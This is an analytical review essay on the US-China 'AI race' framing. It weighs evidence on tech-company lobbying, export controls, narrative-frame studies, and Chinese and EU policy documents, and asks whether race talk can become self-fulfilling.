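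Nobody has counted how often Congress and the White House use this language either. The examples are vivid and come from both parties, which probably makes them seem more typical than they are. At a hearing about China, the three opening speakers who raised the danger from AI all talked about beating China too.

### What the frame costs Asian Americans

Most critics of the arms-race frame worry about safety or war, but in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney argues that it also harms Asian Americans. While working on a timeline of arms-race rhetoric for the AI Now Institute, a research group, McInerney used daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" to collect coverage from 2022 and 2023, and read it closely.

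McInerney finds that writers and officials often present the rivalry as a clash of civilisations, between naturally opposed cultures rather than governments. In July 2023, an Air Force general defended American military AI on the grounds that "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". A journalist traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and the "docility" of its citizens. McInerney connects this framing to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of conquest from Asia, and to the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982, two men from the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death near Detroit, blaming him for lost jobs.

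McInerney argues that the harm comes from treating people of Chinese descent as extensions of the Chinese state. McInerney's main modern example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to catch economic spies. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

McInerney's argument is persuasive about the language and less so about its effects. Alerts for "AI arms race" return people who use the phrase, so they can't show how often it comes with talk of civilisations. The China Initiative covered trade secrets and research of every kind, and it began when the AI version of the frame was still new, so race talk about AI can't have caused it. McInerney can still show that both rest on the same suspicion, which is a reason to expect harm if that suspicion spreads.

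The 2025 hearing has examples for and against McInerney's description. Mahnken told the committee that China is "a low-trust society" whose innovation system "feeds on outside innovation", while America is relatively high-trust and treats war as an art. These claims about national character are close to what McInerney describes. Most of the other speakers blamed the Chinese Communist Party, which at least distinguishes the government from the people. Moolenaar asked how America could welcome innovators from authoritarian countries.

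Rivalry with China has led members of Congress to opposite positions on immigration. In 2021 Senator Tom Cotton and two Republican colleagues proposed denying Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and technology. Krishnamoorthi said at the hearing that 70 percent of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, and that the country could not go on deporting the people it needs to build AI.

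## Technology companies and the race with China

Some of the race language that reaches Congress and the White House comes from technology companies, whose executives testify at hearings, lobby against bills and sell AI to the government. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

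*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, traces statements like this from 2017 to 2025. The paper argues that companies have used the idea of a race with China to push for lighter regulation, military partnerships and, in some cases, export controls. Liu set out much of this argument in Transformer. The examples come from newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, congressional hearings and the press. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors chose them to trace a pattern and did not count company statements about AI that leave China out. Their evidence can therefore show what companies ask for when they invoke China, but not how often they do so.

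### A moving finish line

Liu traces American fear of losing to China to 2017, the year of Beijing's AI plan. At first, companies mostly used this fear to argue against regulation and for defence spending. Wang of Scale told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won contracts worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The speakers profited from the military's interest in AI, but these figures don't show that their speeches caused that interest.

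Under Biden, artificial general intelligence (AGI) became the goal of the race. According to Liu, it became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. If so, delaying China by even a year could decide the outcome, and withholding advanced chips is the obvious way to do it. The administration's last step in this direction was the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which limited how much American AI technology countries around the world could buy. On the day it came out, in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* podcast, the analyst Gregory Allen summarised the reasoning as "it matters a lot that we get there before China."

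Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. His AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, data centres and models. Under that definition, a country wins by selling chips abroad. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the change in more commercial terms, arguing that American technology firms had reached the limits of what they could earn under the export controls and were looking for customers abroad.

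The boundary between these phases is blurry. The most important chip controls date from 7 October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT's release. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* quotes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, saying in September 2022 that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in semiconductors, which he could have said about any strategic industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials and experts first worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI and gradually came to worry mainly about China. A race to AGI was therefore probably one of several motives for the 2022 controls.

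The language of an AI race continued from the Biden administration into the Trump administration, even as policy changed. Biden's officials issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 to help win the race. In May, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks posted, "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go," as CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) reports.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives a similar account with more emphasis on Congress. Its researchers had noticed as early as 2019 that the most vocal advocates of an arms-race view were the technology industry and the US defence establishment. By their account, opponents of regulation cited the race to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. From about 2023, companies also began citing it to seek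 subsidies, public investment and other government support, which AI Now calls "AI arms race 2.0". None of these measures passed, but most technology bills fail in Congress, so this is weak evidence that arguments about China stopped them.

### Zuckerberg, SB 1047 and OpenAI

Three episodes in this history are specific enough to test by asking what the company wanted in each case, whether it stood to gain, and how much its request had to do with China.

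The first was in April 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. Zuckerberg described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook used facial recognition on its users' photographs at the time, so he was arguing against limits on his own company's product. Liu contrasts the testimony with Zuckerberg's jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government.

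This episode supports the claim about self-interest but is a weak example of AI race language. The remark about a strategic threat was about Chinese technology companies in general. Only the remark about facial recognition was about AI, and he made it at a hearing on privacy. CSET's annotators would probably have marked that remark as using the competition frame, but CSET's keyword search would have missed it unless somebody had said "AI" within a few words of it.

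In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, used the race with China to campaign against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had made a broader version of this argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

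The firm had a financial interest in defeating the bill, which would have put costs on companies like those it backs. The link to China is also weak. Safety tests in California would help China only if they slowed American developers enough to lose them the lead. The slogan rests on that assumption, which Abiri disputes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but opponents had also raised other objections, including the burden on small developers, so the veto is little evidence of whether the China argument worked. The industry evidently thought it did, or at least that it was worth repeating. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

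OpenAI's March 2025 comments on Trump's planned AI Action Plan are the most thorough example. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found it invoked in every policy proposal. The Wire China quotes OpenAI's warning that without such measures "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". The table lists four of the requests that companies have tied to the race, all in OpenAI's interest. The last column is an assessment of how strong each connection is.

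| Request | What OpenAI would gain | How much the race with China bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster building of data centres and power supply | Computing power for its models | A lot, if computing power decides who leads |
| Fewer copyright limits on training data | Cheaper training material | A fair amount, if Chinese developers ignore copyright |
| Relief from state AI laws | Lower costs of compliance | Little, unless the laws slow development substantially |
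| More use of AI by federal agencies | Customers | Little, outside the military and intelligence agencies |

The count of more than 30 mentions of China has the usual weaknesses of a raw count. OpenAI was also writing to the drafters of a plan that Trump had ordered to further American dominance in AI, and anyone who wanted something from them had an obvious reason to talk about China. It is more telling that OpenAI cited China even for requests where China hardly matters.

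The White House published the more than 10,000 comments it received on the plan, so a researcher could work out what share mention China and whether companies do so more often than universities, trade unions or private citizens. That would show how unusual OpenAI's references to China were. If 80 percent of company comments and 70 percent of university comments mentioned China, OpenAI's references would look like the usual way of writing to this administration. If the figures were 80 and 15 percent, the claim that companies drive the language would be much stronger.

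### Who sold it to whom

The title of the Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, implies that companies persuaded politicians, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Ted Cruz warned about ceding leadership in AI to China in November 2016, before any of the company statements above. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz told the same hearing that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China", according to the transcript that Abiri cites. Altman was therefore appealing to a view that Cruz and Cantwell already held.

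The influence most likely ran in both directions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was "an open secret in DC" that a proposal gets through once somebody ties it to China. If that is right, companies have good reason to mention China whether or not they started the practice. But the remark is an exaggeration, since the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed despite being tied to China.

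The claim that companies gain from what they ask for is also nearly true by definition, because companies seldom lobby for measures that hurt them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more careful claim, that "many" prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit from it and that "some" are actively pushing recommendations that would benefit them directly. The three episodes above support that version, but they can't show that most uses of the frame serve companies' interests, because they were chosen for their fit.

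A better test is to look for a policy on which companies' interests conflict, and see what they do with the race.

### Both sides of the chip dispute

Anthropic supports strict export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, opposes them. Both companies say their position is the way for the United States to win the AI race with China.

Anthropic argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to "alter the balance of power among nations". It added that the time left to set the terms of the competition is limited. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Under this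 "entente strategy", a group of democracies would build AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became democracies. Countries that refused would face a stronger, AI-equipped military.

Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Oracle, which runs data centres around the world, attacked the diffusion rule before it came out. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also lobbied against stronger controls. The AI Now Institute calls the new arms-race policies a "double-edged sword" because they promise public support to some companies and close off a huge market to others.

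The companies' positions match their business interests fairly well. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chip exports. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the restrictions make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with its models. This supports Liu's general point, since each company argues that beating China requires the policy that suits its business. But it undermines the idea that the race framing serves the industry as a whole, because the two companies use it to argue for opposing policies on chip exports.

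Nvidia's version gained support in Washington in 2025. That August, the Trump administration reversed a ban on selling certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, told The Wire China (2025) that the United States had handed China the key to "their biggest constraint in the AI race". In December, Trump allowed exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip for a 25 percent fee. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the H200 decision as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race.

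### Belief and salesmanship

Some people who use the race argument are sincere, as Liu accepts, but it is hard to tell which ones because a cynical lobbyist would often say the same thing.

The strongest evidence of salesmanship concerns Altman. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is only one official's judgement, but it concerns a specific factual claim that officials could check.

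Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Soon after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a large financial interest in people believing his essay, but anyone who believed it would also want to make those investments.

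An essay in Fortune (2026) accuses Amodei of inconsistency because Anthropic emphasises safety at home while he "has stoked a narrative of an arms race abroad". The two positions are compatible, since someone who thinks AI could soon give one government lasting dominance has reason to fear both a careless developer and an authoritarian winner. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of alarm at its pace, and their views on how powerful AI would become predate the chip controls. The policy could still fail, and critics like Ó hÉigeartaigh think it makes a real race more likely.

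A company's statements can't prove that it believes the argument. They would be more convincing if the company cited the race to support a rule that cost it money, as a chipmaker would by asking for limits on its own exports. None of the examples here does this. Anthropic supports export controls, but they cost it little because the direct losses fall on chipmakers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than saying that companies exaggerate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Whether he is right depends largely on what Chinese officials say and do. If he is, China has a different goal from the one the companies describe. The race could still become real, because China may feel compelled to join if it concludes that the United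 States is already racing.

### A comparison between groups of speakers

Daniel Stone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has come closest to measuring how companies' talk about AI compares with everyone else's. His August 2024 talk, *International AI Narratives Research*, described a sample of about 300,000 words on AI from the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of it came from committee hearings, and the rest included statements by political leaders and social media comments on the same proceedings. Stone sorted the metaphors in the sample into "narrative frames", the familiar stories that groups of metaphors call to mind.

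Industry speakers consistently used the "Journey-Race" frame, which presents progress as a contest of speed towards a prize. Civil servants mostly used a plain "Journey" frame ("we're on the path"), which has movement but no rivals. Advocates and academics used "War" and various other frames. Stone argues that legislators hear industry and civil servants use such similar language that they assume that the two groups agree.

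This is better evidence than a set of chosen quotations because it applies one scheme to all the groups. But the Race frame isn't about China. Stone's main example comes from Amodei's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, in which he called for regular tests and audits as companies "race to be the first". He was describing a race between companies and using it to argue for more oversight. The frame also covers "we need to overcome obstacles to innovation", which mentions no competitor. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), which describes the method more fully, treats an "arms race" as a blend of two frames, War and Race. According to Stone, industry tends to use Race, usually with metaphors of cars or substances, so the finding doesn't show that companies talk about an arms race.

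The published results also give no shares, so no figure supports "most consistently". Diffusion's *Narrative Frames*, from the consultancy where Stone sells advice based on the method, reports 862 coded fragments in 248,293 words, fewer than the 300,000 words given in the talk. An even split among Stone's seven groups of speakers would leave about 120 fragments for each group, or about 40 per group in each of the three jurisdictions.

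Agreement between coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa), was 0.65, just under the usual threshold for tentative conclusions. The bigger problem is that this figure covers only the 22 primary frames, and Journey-Race is a subdivision of one of them, Journey. Two coders could agree that a sentence belongs under Journey but disagree about whether it describes a race. The main finding is that industry and the civil service differ in their use of Journey-Race, so the agreement figure doesn't show whether that finding is reliable.

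Stone offers an explanation for why people see China as the enemy. In this account, advocates tell the public that there is a war but never name a believable enemy, so people settle on a foreign state and then want their own country's companies to win. The idea is appealing, but the talk reports no test of it.

Whole hearings would be better than selected quotations for counting how common race language is, because they include the witnesses who never mention China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and categorises everyone who testified. It looks for dominant themes, particularly those that rest on the industry's idea of the public interest, so it doesn't measure how common race language was. Someone could do that in a few days with the same transcripts and witness list.

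### The part CSET played

CSET, which produced the best available counts of race language in the news for 2012 to 2020, also has ties to the October 2022 chip controls. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. WIRED describes a breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, that they were planning something big and would need his help. The controls followed about six months later.

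In late 2025, on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan argued that technical understanding, rather than lobbying, drives policy on chips and AI. He helped make that policy, so he would naturally prefer this explanation. But industry lobbying alone doesn't explain why the export controls closed a huge market to Nvidia. Think tanks and former academics seem to have mattered more to the 2022 controls than chip companies did.

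This gives little reason to distrust CSET's counts. The researchers who made them criticised the arms-race narrative and found it in a small minority of articles, which an organisation trying to create alarm about China would be unlikely to publish.

The critics have funding ties of their own. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks and now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses all of this except Hashim's tie, which follows from his job. People who worry about catastrophic risk generally want more regulation of AI companies, so they have a reason to discredit the industry's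 favourite argument against it. Liu names the foundation's grantees among those who shaped Biden's policy, but criticises companies and investors most sharply, including by accusing them of chasing contracts and looser regulation.

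## Chinese and European government texts

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American actors created almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. This is partly a claim about China, and China's published plans can help test it. Chinese officials have described AI as a contest between countries since at least 2017, but they rarely name the United States as the opponent and have written very little about AI that would match or surpass people at everything. European officials also write about fierce global competition, mostly to argue that the EU should shape the rules.

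### Three governments, 81 documents

The broadest comparison, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach's *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers 81 national strategies, white papers and policy reports that the United States, China and the EU published between 2016 and mid-2023. It analyses them as stories with a setting, protagonists and a plot.

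An earlier working paper, *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023), explains the method. For the setting, the researchers recorded whether a text presented international relations as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and whether it treated AI mainly as an economic and social matter or as a security one. For the protagonists, they recorded the motives and actions each government attributed to the other two. For the plot, they recorded what a government wanted from AI and how it planned to get it. To settle the coding rules, all three researchers read the same three texts, one from each power, compared results, revised the rules, and repeated the exercise with three more texts.

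| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Competitive, often confrontational | Mostly competitive | Fiercely competitive, with more room for cooperation |
| View of the others | China is the main strategic competitor; Europe is a like-minded but difficult partner | The US is the leader to catch and overtake; the EU is a regulator and a market | The US is a competitor and partner; China is a systemic rival |
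| Plot | Win the AI race, or at least don't lose it | Become an AI superpower by 2030 | Compete through trustworthy AI, as one leader among several |

All three governments treat competition over AI as unavoidable, so the competition framing extends well beyond Washington. National-security framing is less evenly spread. American officials tie leadership in AI to military superiority, while Chinese officials put economic and social change ahead of military uses. The Ash Center's *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition* (2024) draws the same contrast for technology in general, but its claim that China deliberately leaves military applications out of its strategic documents is too strong for AI. In the 2017 plan, the State Council wrote that AI should "elevate national defense strength" and asked civilian and military researchers to share their results.

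The study gives no figure for how common the framing is to compare with the 7 percent that CSET's readers found in the news. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues reconstructed the main story in each set of documents, but that story might fill most of the paragraphs or only the introductions. The documents also serve different purposes. An American commission writes to persuade Congress to spend money, while the State Council writes to instruct ministries and provinces that must obey it. That may explain some of the calmer Chinese tone, and some may come from the fact that armies don't publish their most important plans.

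Lambach and colleagues partly inferred China's view of the United States. They found "virtually no direct reference" to the US or the EU in the 15 Chinese documents coded for the working paper, so they decided from context whom a phrase like "major developed countries" meant. That seems reasonable, but a search for "United States" near "competition" would have found almost nothing.

The word "superpower" can mislead in translations of Chinese texts, because the Chinese word, *qiangguo*, literally means "strong country". In the translations that Lambach and colleagues quote, Chinese officials hope to make China a manufacturing superpower, a network superpower and even an educational superpower, which sounds much odder in English than it probably does in Chinese. China's 2017 AI plan set the milder goal of making the country the main centre of AI innovation.

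The researchers' conclusions about the race changed between the two papers. In 2023 they called "AI arms race" a misnomer, even in a loose sense, and thought that official language about AI had become slightly more down-to-earth. In 2026 they concluded that their results "reinforce expectations of an intensifying 'AI race'" between the US and China. The two conclusions are compatible, since an AI race need not be an arms race. But the documents they studied end in mid-2023, so they can't show whether the race has intensified since.

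### The EU as bystander

Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues write that the EU "comes out more as a bystander" to the rivalry between the US and China, though it strives to lead on international norms and standards. "Bystander" describes the EU's position more than its vocabulary. European officials describe a fiercely competitive world and put global competitiveness at the centre of their plans, so their documents would score high on the competition frame. They would probably score low on national security, because they stress dangers to fundamental rights, democracy and trust.

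*Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence*, an analysis of how China, the US and the EU frame global rules for AI, found all three positioning themselves in a "new race for leadership on AI regulation". Concrete ideas for coordinating those rules seemed secondary. The EU could claim a head start in this race, since its AI Act took effect in August 2024.

Europe's ambition to be one leader among several may owe as much to its limited means as to its values, since a government that can't expect to win has good reason to describe a contest with several winners. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed to a gap between the EU's talk of technological sovereignty and what it had achieved, given its relatively small digital industry and modest investments.

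European language has probably moved closer to America's since the documents in the study were written. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over, and that year the Commission announced a new AI plan under the heading "Shaping Europe's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Two examples can't establish a trend, but applying the same coding scheme to documents from 2023 onwards would be an easy way to check for one.

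### What Chinese planners wrote

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) uses both arms-race and national-security language. It says China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in the competition over AI, partly to protect national security, because the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security and issuing their own plans. Arms races start in roughly this way, but most of China's response was industrial. The plan's targets include a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030.

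In August 2025, a month after the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, China's State Council issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy, usually called AI+, promotes the use of AI. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, and sets out work in six areas: science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and global cooperation. None of the six passages mentions a rival state. National security comes up in half a sentence, after workplace safety and disaster relief. Officials are to treat AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and help poorer countries build their own capacity.

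That kind of generosity is also a way to compete. Di Dongsheng, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, expects cut-throat competition between American and Chinese AI in third countries, and in *China's AI Strategy* he urges China to win influence there with open-source models and low prices. The subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao's strategy in the Chinese civil war. Di doesn't speak for the State Council, but his argument shows that a text can support an AI race without using the language of one.

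The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which China's legislature passed in March 2026, is harder in tone. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the opening chapter warns of "hegemony and power politics", describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever", and says China must "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". The passage names no country, but most Chinese officials would take the hegemon to be the United States.

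Experts disagreed about the tone on AI in China's 15th Five-Year Plan. A commentary in Caixin Global, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), called it "remarkably subdued". In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert responses, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described a "sharper, more security-driven technology agenda" organised around AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He saw striking similarities with America's *AI Action Plan*, since both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition.

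Chorzempa's count shows that AI matters far more to Chinese planners than it did in 2021, before ChatGPT, but counting mentions of AI doesn't show how they frame it. His examples of competitive language are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the EUCLERA translation, the line he quotes about "fierce international competition" describes China's whole situation, including its economy and diplomacy. Another phrase he quotes, "storm heavily fortified positions", is probably a rendering of *gongjian*, a military term that Chinese officials also use for campaigns against poverty and pollution. Chorzempa also has China "win" the strategic initiative where EUCLERA's translators use "secure". A keyword search of translated documents would therefore partly measure the translators' word choices.

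The promise of "extraordinary measures" comes closer to the exceptional measures of securitisation theory. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the measures are meant to support China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. They seem to mean unusual amounts of money and coordination, since Chinese policymaking involves little open bargaining that the government could suspend. The security language is plainer on the military side, where Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems.

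### One clause on general AI

Much American discussion treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal of the AI race. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, a document of about 140 pages, mentions AGI in one clause at the end of a sentence about other kinds of AI. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* gives the text in Chinese and English. In the English version, the state will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

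Even so, the consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether it does depends on the translation. In the DigiChina collection, the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose" AI. It suggests a tool with many uses, while American definitions usually emphasise a machine with human-like intelligence. She also notes that the government's annual work report, which sets priorities for 2026, left the term out. She reads its presence in one document and absence from the other as prudence, with Beijing treating general AI as worth researching but not staking the country's future on it. The online post concluded, less flatteringly, that the planners probably don't understand what AGI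 would mean.

Costigan's reading fits better with what Chinese policymakers have been doing. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that their goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services (Chan, 2026). Still, a short clause in a public plan is weak evidence about secret programmes. Triolo notes that the plan also calls for exploring ultra-large computing clusters, which would help in building general AI whether or not anyone used the term.

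However, in May 2021 Xi Jinping told a meeting of leading Chinese scientists that innovation in science and technology had become the main battlefield of strategic competition between countries. He used this war metaphor four years before Trump's AI plan. He was talking about technology in general, so a count limited to AI would leave the remark out, but he presumably meant to include AI.

Some Chinese companies now describe their goals much as American ones do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to create AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba alongside Meta among established technology companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. This evidence undermines any claim that the goal is purely American. But a company can want to build superintelligence without saying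 that China must build it before the United States. Statements that combine the two would matter most for Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, but the published plans contain none.

### March 2018 and May 2019

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, a preprint from August 2026, tries to establish when the two governments' language hardened and which of them moved first. Close reading of a few plans can't show either. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other, which produced a daily record of each side's hostility toward the other.

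They found that Washington's language became lastingly adversarial in March 2018, and Beijing's followed 14 months later, in May 2019. American uncertainty about China's intentions declined steadily as more officials came to see China as a competitor or as a power bent on changing the international order.

The researchers then asked what predicts a harder Chinese tone. A simple model of this kind looks like this:

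Chinese hostility today = a + b × (recent Chinese hostility) + c × (recent American hostility) + error

The b term is there because a government that was hostile last week will probably be hostile this week, whatever anyone else says. If c is reliably above zero, Washington's past statements help predict Beijing's next ones, even after accounting for Beijing's own past statements. Economists call this Granger causality, but it doesn't establish that Washington's statements cause Beijing's.

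In the preprint, confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese posture, but Beijing's descriptions of itself that stressed nationalism, growing capabilities or interests did not. This counts against the common view that China became hostile because it grew stronger or more nationalistic, at least as far as official documents reflect these changes.

It's harder to say whether the American statements caused the change. On most weekdays a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry takes questions from reporters, many of them about something an American official has just said. If a senator attacks China on Monday, the spokesperson will reject the attack on Tuesday, and the model will record American hostility followed by Chinese hostility, even if nobody in Beijing has changed their mind. An effect that lasted for months would be much better evidence than one that faded within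 a week.

American officials also tend to announce things before they do them. In March 2018 President Trump ordered tariffs on Chinese goods. In May 2019 trade talks broke down, and his administration raised tariffs and restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Beijing may have been responding to these measures rather than to the statements that preceded them. The 14-month gap has a similar explanation, since a government has reason to keep its language polite during trade negotiations. Chinese officials may have given up on Washington well before their documents showed it.

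Gemini was trained on text written after the trade war, so information about later events may lead it to interpret an ambiguous statement from 2018 as hostile. Hiding the dates would help only a little, because the names and events in a document usually reveal the year. Random errors would matter less, because they mostly make a real relationship look weaker.

The result is still some evidence that American talk provokes China. American hostility helped predict later Chinese hostility, and without that link the claim would be hard to defend.

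However, the documents cover the whole relationship, so a condemnation over Taiwan or Hong Kong counts as much as a speech about AI. The turning points for AI may be different. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates the new era of competition over innovation to the first chip controls and ChatGPT in late 2022. The State Council was already calling AI a focus of international competition in July 2017, eight months before the turn in Washington. That statement therefore wasn't a response to the lasting American hostility that the preprint dates to 2018.

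### Whether talk of a race can start one

The idea that race talk can be self-fulfilling predates all of this evidence. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, a few months after China's plan, treats the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. The paper also looks for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation. It cites China's goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers as real changes in strategy, so it doesn't treat the race as pure invention.

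Others have since repeated the warning. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms-race narrative "introduces significant new risks", and CSET researchers raised a similar concern in 2020. In June 2026 the Bennett School at Cambridge published a collection of essays against describing AI as a zero-sum competition. According to Computer Weekly, in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think that whether the framing is accurate matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling. These are still arguments, and they are no better supported than they were eight years ago.

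The claim is true of AI only if Americans describe AI as a race, Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing, they speed up or arm in response, and Americans then point to that response as proof. The preprint is evidence only about the second step, and only about tone, which is an uncertain guide to policy. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, reports that Chinese talk of American decline spiked after Trump's election and again after his re-election, but that these shifts did not closely track changes in China's foreign policy.

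The case that American talk changed Chinese behaviour is stronger if the talk worked through American policy. Chan told the committee that two rounds of American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on advanced chips from October 2022, "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Chinese firms supplied 41 percent of China's market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent before 2023. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades, so the controls sped up an existing programme. Fear of losing the AI race was one of several motives for the controls, so race talk partly caused a real contest over chips.

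That contest isn't a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent" on such a race, and warns the United States against provoking it. Lambach and colleagues worried in 2023 that the three powers could trap themselves in a security dilemma, where each side's precautions frighten the others into taking more, though they thought this very unlikely. American officials have since become more openly ambitious, so the odds have probably risen, but the Chinese plans of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about adoption and self-reliance.

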